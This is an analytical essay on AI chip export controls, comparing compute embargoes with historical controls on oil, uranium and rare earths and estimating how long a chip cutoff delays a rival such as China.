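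The chips could also report where they are. A chip would exchange signals with several computers at known locations and measure the delay. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip to one of these computers takes one millisecond, the chip is within 150 kilometres of that computer. This method is accurate enough to identify the country in most cases, and a chip in the wrong country could switch itself off.

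Hendrycks and colleagues want these measures mainly to keep chips from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They propose deterrence for great powers, with each side ready to sabotage a project that might give the other a monopoly on advanced AI. Their uranium comparison therefore lends little support to denying chips to a country as large as China.

Others want to use chips as the United States once used reactor fuel. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement and argues that export controls preserve the option of using the "chokehold on compute" to strengthen an international AI agency. Cullen O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" (2024) copies Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace more openly. Member countries would regulate their own AI developers, share AI's benefits widely and jointly restrict supplies to countries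 that stayed out.

One difficulty for these plans, which Sastry and colleagues admit in a footnote, is that uranium is the material an enrichment plant processes, while a chip does the processing. A chip is more like a centrifuge, and a data centre is more like the enrichment plant. Under Atoms for Peace, the United States sold customers fuel but not enrichment plants, so they had to keep returning for more. A country that buys 100,000 chips has bought the equivalent of an enrichment plant. Renting out chips is closer to supplying reactor fuel, because the owner can stop the service.

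Uranium's enrichment level also tells inspectors its likely use, whereas a count of chips would not show what the chips were for. Uranium enriched to 4 per cent is for a power station, while uranium at 90 per cent is almost certainly for a bomb or a warship's reactor. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) accepts that compute is a practical bottleneck for advanced research but objects to treating it as a measure of how dangerous a system would be as a weapon. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that civil and military nuclear programmes are sharply distinct and that AI has no equivalent division.

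Uranium ore turned out to be plentiful, but countries could still control enrichment, which depends on skill and machinery, as chipmaking does. This history contradicts one argument in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, which rejects the nuclear comparison altogether. It argues that nuclear technology depends on rare, geographically concentrated materials, while AI has no input that a few countries can keep from the rest.

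Another difference, as AI Frontiers rightly says, is that even one crude bomb transforms a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. This makes partial controls more worthwhile for compute than for uranium, though AI Frontiers counts it against nuclear-style controls. General Groves's near-monopoly of ore was of little use once the Soviet Union had found enough elsewhere for a first bomb. By contrast, a chip control that halves a rival's compute is useful even though the other half gets through.

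Nvidia's Jensen Huang and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued over the uranium comparison in April 2026. Huang called it "a lousy analogy" and said the case for controls works only if China has no compute, when it already has plenty. Patel replied that he was not assuming any threshold, because every additional chip helps a developer train a better model or run more copies of it. Nvidia sells chips, which is a reason for caution about Huang's view, and Patel's argument is stronger because chips, unlike uranium, have no such threshold.

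Sastry and colleagues find the nuclear record encouraging because few countries have built bombs. But according to the magazine Asterisk, this is mainly because the great majority of governments weighed the drawbacks and chose not to build one. Hardly any government has chosen to do without AI, so the same kind of controls on compute would have to hold back far more buyers.

Critics have made most of these objections before. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She thinks the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ, partly because it shows what is unlikely to work. One of these works concludes from the Baruch Plan that rivals will not see a proposal as fair if it locks in one country's lead. China would have the same objection to a Secure Chips Agreement drafted by the United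 States.

### "Sovereign AI" and the oil concession

Nvidia uses the term "sovereign AI" for a country's ability to produce AI with its own infrastructure, data, workforce and business networks. It works with more than ten governments on sovereign AI projects, and the big cloud companies sell "sovereign" services to European customers.

Yew and colleagues find that these offers resemble the old oil concessions in their language and the dependence they create. Aramco called its business in Saudi Arabia the "Arabian-American Partnership" and presented itself as a builder of the modern state. Nvidia also talks of partnership and national leadership, and it has urged Japan to generate more electricity for AI. Oil companies trained local staff to operate their equipment but kept engineering and research at home. Nvidia has trained more than 100,000 developers in India, largely on its own tools.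 Companies that use its main software package commercially need licences that start at $4,500 per processor per year, or $45 million a year for a data centre with 10,000 processors.

Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is imperfect. Oil companies came to a country for something already there, while AI companies bring their product with them. Oil also exists only in certain places, whereas Nvidia says every country can produce its own AI. Yew and colleagues answer that AI companies still take land, electricity, data and cheap labour from their hosts, much as oil companies did.

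A bigger difference is who has money tied up in the project. In Vernon's obsolescing bargain, an oil company lost its bargaining power once it had paid for the wells. Nvidia collects its money when it delivers the chips. The government or its state company then has an expensive building full of ageing processors and needs the vendor for the next generation. In these deals it is the host whose bargaining power is likely to decline after the investment. (A foreign cloud company that builds its own data centre is more exposed, since it cannot take the building home. But a government that seized the building would get machines without new software or replacements.)

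The contracts also differ on exclusivity. D'Arcy had the sole right to Persia's southern oil for sixty years, while a government that buys from Nvidia can usually buy from AMD as well. G42 had to give up Huawei equipment under pressure from American officials, not because a supplier's contract required it. The industry is concentrated, though. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The oil companies' market-sharing agreement of 1928 had a somewhat wider reach.

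The comparison is most useful for understanding the power to stop a service. Yew and colleagues note that cloud companies can cut a customer off, as Microsoft did to an Israeli military unit in 2025. Governments can do the same through the companies. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) explains why the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026 affected every user. The US government had required licences only for foreign users, but Anthropic could not quickly tell them from American ones. Businesses and public bodies in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts.

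Woodward and Rogoyski, two academics at the University of Surrey, think only a handful of countries could train leading models themselves. They think a country could realistically run models on its own hardware, including models that anyone can download. The country would then have weaker AI than the best American services, but nobody could switch it off from abroad.

### Eight features compared

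| Question | Oil | Uranium | Rare earths | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it keep working after a cutoff? | No, users burn it | Fuel for a few years, a bomb for decades | Yes, inside finished products | Yes, for years |
| How fast does it lose value? | Slowly | Slowly | Slowly | Fast, as newer chips appear |
| What limits the supply? | Geology | Geology for ore, skill for enrichment | Mostly skill in processing | Skill |
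| Who must agree to withhold it? | Most exporters | Almost every supplier | China alone | The United States and about four partners |
| Can a buyer use it from abroad? | No | Only by importing electricity | Only by importing finished goods | Yes, over a network |
| Can the supplier trace it? | Badly | Well | Badly, once it is in a product | Large sites well, single chips badly |
| Can the buyer do with less? | Very little at first, more later | Not for a first bomb | Often, after a redesign | Yes for a fixed task, less so in a race |
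| Does the target hold something the supplier needs? | Seldom | No, in the Soviet case | Sometimes | Yes, in China's case |

### What the buyer still has

Cutting off a country's supply of AI chips stops it from adding compute but doesn't take away the compute it already has. Chips resemble rare earth magnets in this respect. A car with a dysprosium magnet in its motor runs until it wears out, so a magnet shortage stops only the production of new cars. A fuel shortage also stops machines already in use. A motorist who cannot buy petrol stops driving within days, and a reactor runs for a year or two on the fuel inside it.

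The lifespan of AI chips is uncertain because big AI data centres are new. The software engineer Sean Goedecke has collected scattered evidence that the chips last a long time. Google claims to have eight-year-old AI processors running at full load. The head of Amazon's cloud business said in February 2026 that it had never retired a server with A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020. An anonymous commenter described a university cluster that lost fewer than a fifth of its processors in six years, or under 4 per cent a year.

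In June 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told shareholders that data centres built with smuggled chips would fail because Nvidia would not support or repair them (The Next Web, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says smuggled data centres are a dead end*, 2026). Nvidia had good reason to play down smuggling. If 4 per cent of the chips failed each year, an owner could do without the broken ones. Smugglers have also had no trouble finding customers.

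Chips lose their economic value much faster than they break. Renting an H100 cost more than $8 an hour at the peak and $2.10 in December 2025, according to Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* (2025). Some of that fall came from the growing supply of H100s rather than from better chips. Fortune (2025) cites analysts who say that better software has made the older A100 two or three times as fast as it was at launch, and that a larger number of old chips can often replace new ones for running a finished model. But Epoch AI assumes that nobody will train the best models on A100s again.

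This makes stockpiling much less effective than it is for oil. Oil stored in a salt cavern will be as useful in five years as it is today, but the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. If a country owned a tenth of that stock and then bought no more, it would own about 3 per cent after another year of such growth and 1 per cent after two. A buyer that wants to keep up must keep buying, so the supplier keeps its leverage with each new generation of chips. Manufacturers with factories abroad kept their bargaining power over host governments in much the same way, while oil companies with old wells lost theirs.

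### Who can stop the supply

AI Frontiers regards a monopoly based on skill as temporary, because Chinese companies can learn what TSMC and ASML know. They probably will, but monopolies based on geology have not lasted well either, as the United States found with uranium. Processing skill has spread more slowly. The chemistry of separating heavy rare earths was no secret, yet Lynas did not do it until fifteen years after the 2010 crisis, partly because prices were low. The leading chip companies also keep advancing. Patel told Huang that China will still be on 7-nanometre chips while Nvidia moves to 3 nanometres and below.

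A lead in skill, though, is lost permanently once others learn the skill. When an oil field runs dry, its customers may have to return to suppliers they had left, but engineers who have learned to build an extreme-ultraviolet lithography machine will not need ASML again.

Controlling chips requires more governments to cooperate than controlling rare earths did, but fewer than controlling oil. China could hold up rare earth shipments to Japan on its own. The Arab oil producers had to act together, and Iran raised its output as they cut theirs. The Netherlands could in principle stop the supply of the newest chips by itself, because only ASML makes the machines needed to produce them. In practice China can do a good deal with older machines, so Washington also needs the cooperation of Japan on equipment, South Korea on memory and Taiwan on processors. A uranium embargo needed wider agreement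 than any of these, because a single supplier of a few hundred tons could defeat it.

### Remote use and tracing

Unlike oil, which has to reach the engine that burns it, a chip can serve a user on another continent. Remote access therefore leaves a gap in a policy of denial, which Washington tried to close in November 2026. It also makes coercion easier, because the owner of a data centre can stop the service the same afternoon but has no such control over a chip it has sold. A government that wanted to keep this leverage over its customers would rent chips to them rather than sell them.

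Even that control is incomplete, because a developer that trains a model on rented chips can copy the model's weights and take them elsewhere. Sastry and colleagues find no obvious parallel in nuclear history, where blueprints were of little use to a country without nuclear material.

Uranium is easier to trace than anything else in the table. Detectors at ports can pick up its radiation, and inspectors can weigh it as it enters and leaves a plant. Oil is harder to trace because refineries mix oil from different countries, and in 1973 companies got it around the embargo by swapping cargoes. Rare earths are hard to trace once they have been made into magnets and the magnets built into motors.

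Chips are harder to classify. A single processor emits nothing and fits in hand luggage, and estimates of how many chips have been smuggled into China vary enormously. But nobody can hide a site that uses as much power as a city. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* has located 86 such sites from satellite images and permits, and these hold about 44 per cent of the world's AI compute. Hendrycks and colleagues propose building location checks into chips, which would help track the rest. The checks would do little about chips already in China, whose owners have no reason to install an update that adds them.

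### Doing with less and hitting back

Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that better algorithms, gaps in enforcement and a fast-growing grey market have already undermined the idea that chips are a permanent chokepoint. Huang also thinks most progress in AI has come from algorithms. If so, a buyer can replace chips with better algorithms, as Hitachi replaced some of the dysprosium in its magnets.

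IAPS argues persuasively that more efficient training does not remove the need for more chips. DeepSeek's V3 model matched GPT-4, a model from 2023, for roughly a tenth of the training cost, but companies responded to cheaper training by training larger models and serving more users, not by buying fewer chips. Efficient algorithms also spread, and a developer with ten times the chips can use them at ten times the scale. A manufacturer can solve a dysprosium shortage by using magnets that need less of it, because its motors only have to work, whereas an AI developer has to keep up with rivals who are also improving.

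Better algorithms will eventually get a country to any fixed level of ability, however few chips it has, but they help much less if it is trying to catch up with the leaders. Test results for Kimi K3, a Chinese model that anyone can download, give some idea of the gap. Woodward and Rogoyski report that British and American government testers tried it on a simulated 32-step attack in July 2026. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, and the best American models did so six or seven times.

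Huang also argues that China has so much cheap electricity that it can use more of its older chips. Patel put Huawei's 910C at between a third and a half of an H200, so China would need two or three 910Cs to match each H200. Cheap electricity would help China run them, but for now it is short of chips, not electricity. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 per cent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee.

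China differs most from earlier targets in its ability to retaliate. When the United States and Britain bought up the Congo's uranium, the Soviet Union had nothing they needed for their own bombs. In 1941, Japan could answer an oil embargo only by force. China can withhold magnets and minerals, and by doing so in 2025 it made the United States suspend an export rule. The Gulf states can offer energy and money, which gives them some influence over the terms on which they get chips, but they could not do comparable damage.

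### One month, one year and five years after a cutoff

Suppose a country imports all its oil, magnets and AI chips, and the suppliers of 90 per cent of each stop selling to it while the rest of the world trades as usual.

In the first month, the oil cutoff causes a panic but no physical shortage. If the country holds a stock equal to 90 days of imports and can still buy a tenth of its usual imports, the stock lasts 100 days. Prices jump and the government starts rationing, because everyone can calculate when the stock will run out. A magnet cutoff does damage sooner. Carmakers with a week's supply stop their production lines, as several did in 2025, though others have enough for months.

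When a country is cut off from new AI chips, its existing data centres keep running as before. If the world's compute continues to triple every year, after a month the country has about 9 per cent less than if it had kept pace, and few users would notice. However, its companies can lose access to compute they rent abroad on the first day.

By the end of the first year, the oil stock has been gone for eight months, and the country can function only if other exporters sell to it. In 1973 they did, and the countries the embargo named were hardly worse off than anyone else. Japan in 1941 had no other sellers and went to war after four months, with most of its stock unused. The magnet shortage has narrowed by the end of the year, because engineers have redesigned some motors and traders bring in material through third countries. Only factories that need a particular element, such as dysprosium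 or yttrium, are still in trouble.

The chip cutoff has begun to hurt the country, which has only a third of the compute it would otherwise have had. Its existing AI services still work, and they may have improved, because its researchers have found better algorithms. But its developers cannot train models as large as their competitors', and they have to choose between training new models and serving their customers.

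After five years the oil and magnet cutoffs matter much less. The country has found other sellers, and people have replaced cars and boilers with ones that use less fuel. New separation plants and magnet factories have opened, so a second cutoff would do far less damage.

The gap in chips is probably still growing. If compute elsewhere only doubled each year, a country that added none would after five years have 3 per cent of what it would have had by keeping pace. In practice, a country would add some by smuggling chips or making its own, and China would add a good deal more than most. But it would have to build several difficult industries at once, including lithography and high-bandwidth memory, before its output grew faster than its rivals'.

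A threat to stop selling chips therefore suits a government that is content to wait while its rival falls behind, but is of little use for winning a concession at next month's summit. The difference in speed also matters when both sides have something to withhold. If the United States stopped selling chips and China stopped selling rare earths on the same day, American car factories could be idle within weeks, while Chinese data centres would still be running the chips they already had.

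## How much time a chip embargo buys

A country that cannot buy new AI chips can still find algorithms that do more with the chips it has. Suppose it has 1/*g* of the leader's compute, and better algorithms multiply the effect of that compute by *r* each year. After *t* years its effective compute is *r*^*t*/*g* of the leader's present level. It reaches that level when *r*^*t* equals *g*, which takes

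**ln *g* / ln *r* years**

where ln is the natural logarithm. With *r* = 3, a 7-fold gap takes about 1.8 years to close and a 12-fold gap about 2.3. Every doubling of the gap adds the same amount of time, between seven and eight months at this value of *r*, so halving a rival's compute buys well under a year.

### How fast algorithms improve

Estimates of *r* vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 6, taken from a 2024 study.

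| Compute gap | Years to close at *r* = 2 | At *r* = 3 | At *r* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| 5-fold | 2.3 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 7-fold | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| 12-fold | 3.6 | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| 17-fold | 4.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 |

A newer experiment points to the low end. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained and tested small models using different combinations of public model designs and text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data helped as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and better designs as much as a 3.7-fold increase. If the two gains multiply, the total is 44-fold in six years, or about 1.9-fold a year. At that rate, a 7-fold gap would take about three years to close.

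That figure is probably too low for today's leading models. It covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and not reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards a model for solving problems. The training runs behind it were also hundreds of thousands of times smaller than the one for DeepSeek's V3. V3 suggests a higher rate, because it matched GPT-4 about 21 months later for a tenth of the training cost. That is a 3.7-fold reduction per year, although cheaper computation accounts for some of it.

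The size of training runs matters because some algorithms help mainly at large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example in which a design saves 10 per cent in a small run but makes a run 100,000 times larger four times as efficient. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two such changes produced 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of the efficiency gains it measured between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text.

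A country limited to small clusters might therefore have a much lower *r* than the leader. If it could use only the other 12 per cent of the gains, an *r* of 3 would fall to 1.14, and a 7-fold gap would take almost 15 years to close. That estimate is far too pessimistic for China, whose laboratories already train on thousands of chips and adopted both changes long ago. But it suggests that an embargo harms a country more if it has not yet built large clusters.

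### Why China is only months behind

In November 2026 the writer Dan Wang put the American lead in AI models at six to nine months and the compute gap at about 7-fold, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end of the lead. The formula gives 1.8 years for a 7-fold compute gap at *r* = 3.

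Most of the difference arises because the formula assumes that the restricted side adds no chips, whereas Chinese companies have kept adding them. If a country's own compute grows *h*-fold each year, the time becomes ln *g* / ln(*r* × *h*). The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about 5-fold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. If Chinese laboratories have kept pace, *h* is 5, and the 7-fold gap amounts to nearly nine months at *r* = 3. Over the whole range of *r*, it amounts to seven to ten months, close to what Wang reports.

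The agreement is partly luck, because other things also affect the lag. Chinese developers learn from American ones by reading their papers and by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress depends on capabilities extracted from American models. This shortens the lag, but only while American companies fail to stop it.

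A national total is also a poor guide to how much compute one laboratory can use. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* estimated that Google had about 15 per cent of the world's advanced compute, OpenAI 5 to 10 per cent and DeepSeek barely 1 per cent. It suggested that China could catch up by pooling its chips in one project, and in its scenario China had 15 per cent of the world total. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned only about a third of that share at the end of 2025.

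The leader also keeps advancing during an embargo. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* says GPT-4 was trained on about 25,000 processors and cites estimates that a leading model could need millions by 2030. If the leader's hardware grows fivefold a year, the restricted side's does not grow, and both use the same algorithms at *r* = 3, the restricted side advances at about 40 per cent of the leader's speed. A complete embargo would add about seven months to the lag for every year it lasted, or six to eight months if *r* is anywhere between 6 and 2. Smuggling, rentals and domestic production would all reduce the added lag.

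The two sides would not be equal even if their models were equally good, because running a model takes chips too. With one-seventh of the compute, a country can run one-seventh as many copies to serve customers, search for software flaws or do research. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2025) adds that developers need compute for the experiments that lead to better algorithms. The restricted side's *r* may therefore fall as its chips run short, unless it can copy others' results.

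### Two policies and four outcomes

In December 2026 Rhodium Group projected the gap between the compute installed in the United States and all the compute available to Chinese firms, including what they rent abroad. In its transactional scenario, President Trump lets Chinese companies rent compute from the large American cloud providers. In its strict enforcement scenario, the United States closes off remote access and smuggling and withdraws the H200 licences. Both assume that Washington shuts the unregulated channels, which it had only begun to do with the November rule on remote access.

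| Policy | Gap in 2027 | Gap in 2030, weak Chinese chip production | Gap in 2030, strong Chinese chip production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7-fold | 5-fold | 3-fold |
| Strict enforcement | 12-fold | 17-fold | 5-fold |

Rhodium's researchers think the most likely outcome is a muddle between the two, because Washington fears Chinese retaliation and because technology executives' influence in the White House rises and falls.

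If China gets no new hardware, raising the gap from 7-fold to 12-fold in 2027 adds about six months at *r* = 3. If both sides' hardware grows 5-fold a year, it adds two to three months. In 2030, the choice of policy could matter more or less than that, depending on how many chips China makes.

The reason is easier to see if we express China's compute as a share of the American total, assuming that total is the same in all four cases. With weak Chinese production, China's compute equals 20 per cent of the American total under the transactional policy and 6 per cent under strict enforcement. Strong production raises these shares to 33 and 20 per cent. Under either policy, the additional Chinese chips are worth about 14 per cent of the American total. They increase Chinese compute by two-thirds when China also has access to American chips, but more than triple it when China has little else.

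Access to American compute is worth about the same 14 per cent, so a successful expansion of Chinese factories would cancel out strict enforcement by 2030. (These shares come from rounded ratios and are only approximate.)

### What China's factories can make

Memory may now limit China's production of AI chips more than processors do. SemiAnalysis earlier forecast that SMIC's capacity for advanced chips would be 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Huawei would need at most 20,000 a month to make millions of its Ascend processors. But each finished chip also needs high-bandwidth memory, which China can barely make yet. That helps explain why Epoch AI puts Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's.

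Chinese chips are also worse. Feith writes in an article for the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, that Nvidia's best chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's and could be 17 times as powerful by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, new in 2026, still lagged behind Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Feith favours strict controls, but Blablová and Rahman of Epoch AI reach a similar conclusion. They find that Chinese hardware has been closing the gap on several measures, but that the leading Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, still rely mainly on Nvidia.

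This evidence fits weak Chinese production much better than strong production, at least until 2028. To hold a fifth of the American total in 2030 without American chips, China would have to raise output very steeply. If stocks double every year, three-quarters of the chips in use at the end of 2030 will be less than two years old, so Chinese factories would have to supply close to a fifth of what American companies buy in 2029 and 2030. The 4 per cent is far below that, although the comparison is inexact because Huawei is not China's only chipmaker and Nvidia also sells to other countries.

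A breakthrough in memory could change this quickly, since SMIC would already have the capacity to make the processors. The forecast for 2030 therefore depends heavily on the memory maker CXMT and on whether the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea keep restricting exports of the machines and memory that China lacks.

Estimates of new supply support the same conclusion. The Institute for Progress (IFP) calculated that if the United States banned all AI chip exports to China in 2026 and nobody smuggled any, America would gain 31 times as much computing power that year as China. If Nvidia could sell China the B30A, a less powerful version of its newest chip, the ratio would fall below 4. These ratios cover only the computing power added in 2026, not the total installed, which Rhodium compared. Because of the chips China already owns, the total gap would start well below 31-fold and widen as those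 chips became a smaller share of the total.

No embargo has come close to eliminating smuggling. In *No Red Flags*, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) report that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts for each H100, including cooling and networking, that is enough to power roughly a million of them. Part of their evidence is public. China records importing 75 times as much server value from Taiwan as Taiwan records exporting to China. A mismatch is normal when goods pass through a third country, because China lists where they were made and Taiwan lists where it shipped them. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, far too much for ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. If they are right, better enforcement could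 widen the gap considerably before Chinese factories can make up the loss.

### Whether a lead of months can become permanent

Supporters of strict controls hope that a short delay will be enough. Their reasoning, as Rhodium Group describes it, centres on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. Models cannot yet build their successors without human help, but they may be close. If they start to do so while the United States has far more compute, its laboratories could gain a permanent lead. Anthropic supports strict controls and urges Washington not to help China catch up, though as a competitor of the Chinese laboratories it would also gain commercially. For safety, some supporters also want American companies to slow down at the most dangerous stage, but they think the country can risk this only if China slows down as well.

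Faster algorithmic progress makes a lead permanent only if rivals cannot learn the leader's methods. Suppose the hardware gap stays at 7-fold and AI doubles the pace of algorithmic progress in the leading country, so that it makes two years' progress in one and its *r* rises from 3 to 9. If the other side's *r* stays at 3, the gap in effective compute triples each year, to 21-fold and then 63-fold. But if the leader's methods reach the other side after six months, the leader is never more than 3-fold ahead in algorithms, and the gap stops growing at 21-fold.

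There is good evidence that research has sped up at one company, Anthropic. METR, an evaluator with access to internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI help with the research probably explained most of the increase. Outsiders cannot easily check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations.

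The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist offers an alternative explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of comments on the forum LessWrong. On a public index of AI capabilities, OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models trained to reason by reinforcement learning. Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have adopted the same kind of training later. METR saw internal evidence that nostalgebraist did not, but the public figures alone are not enough to show which explanation is right.

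In October 2026, by contrast, Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, although AI wrote most of its production code. People still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of code changes. In an interview published on 29 November, however, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called AI's help in building new models a major factor in its recent gains, The News International reported. Only the October finding rested on measurements, but the situation may also have changed in the weeks between the two statements.

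OpenAI's figures are the most dramatic and the hardest to interpret. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the error of OpenAI's models in predicting unseen text fell 7.1 times as fast after February 2026 as before. It would be a mistake to multiply *r* by seven on this basis. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), offers a more ordinary explanation in *gw's Shortform*, that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of human research and a backlog of unused compute all at once. The measure also does not account for reinforcement learning, as Anthropic's chief scientist Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Two broader indices of capability show no similar break in trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet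 och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

Even a real doubling of research speed might not lead to another. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers runaway progress far from inevitable. A twofold speed-up rules out the view that a shortage of compute for experiments would stop AI from helping much at all, but the shortage could still slow progress later. This uncertainty matters less for an embargo, because the side with seven times the chips can run more experiments if those are the bottleneck and more AI researchers if they are not.

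How fast the gains spread is less certain. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were meant to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers", so it evidently thinks it has methods worth hiding. Google had plenty of compute and faced no embargo, yet in October it reported no speed-up comparable to Anthropic's. On the other hand, if nostalgebraist is right, Anthropic took about a year to match what OpenAI had done, and a well-equipped rival can catch up on its own. Chinese laboratories have also stayed within months of the leaders so far, with far fewer chips.

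Opponents of strict controls, including Nvidia's Jensen Huang, argue that an embargo also speeds up the rival's own chip industry. Some evidence supports this. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) notes that American controls coincided with faster Chinese chip production, and that Chinese developers had begun running and sometimes training models on domestic chips. But Beijing wanted its own industry anyway and discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips when Washington allowed them. IFP concludes that selling China more chips would probably do little to slow its drive for self-reliance.

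Rhodium's numbers also suggest that this objection is weaker than it sounds. If strict enforcement caused Chinese production to be strong instead of weak, the gap in 2030 would be 5-fold, the same as under the transactional policy with weak production, and the United States would have had a wider lead in 2027. The drawback would come later, because China would have little reason to fear another embargo once it had its own supply of good chips.

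The value of a lead in AI also depends on what the leading country can do with it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) lists turning an advantage in AI into a decisive advantage over other countries as a separate challenge for any American national project, along with keeping control of the AI. The Chinese government may also have a different goal. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers want to put AI to use rather than achieve artificial general intelligence. Nine-month-old models would serve many of those uses well enough. The United States was the only nuclear power for four years, several times as long as its present lead in AI, but it won few lasting concessions from the Soviet Union in that time.
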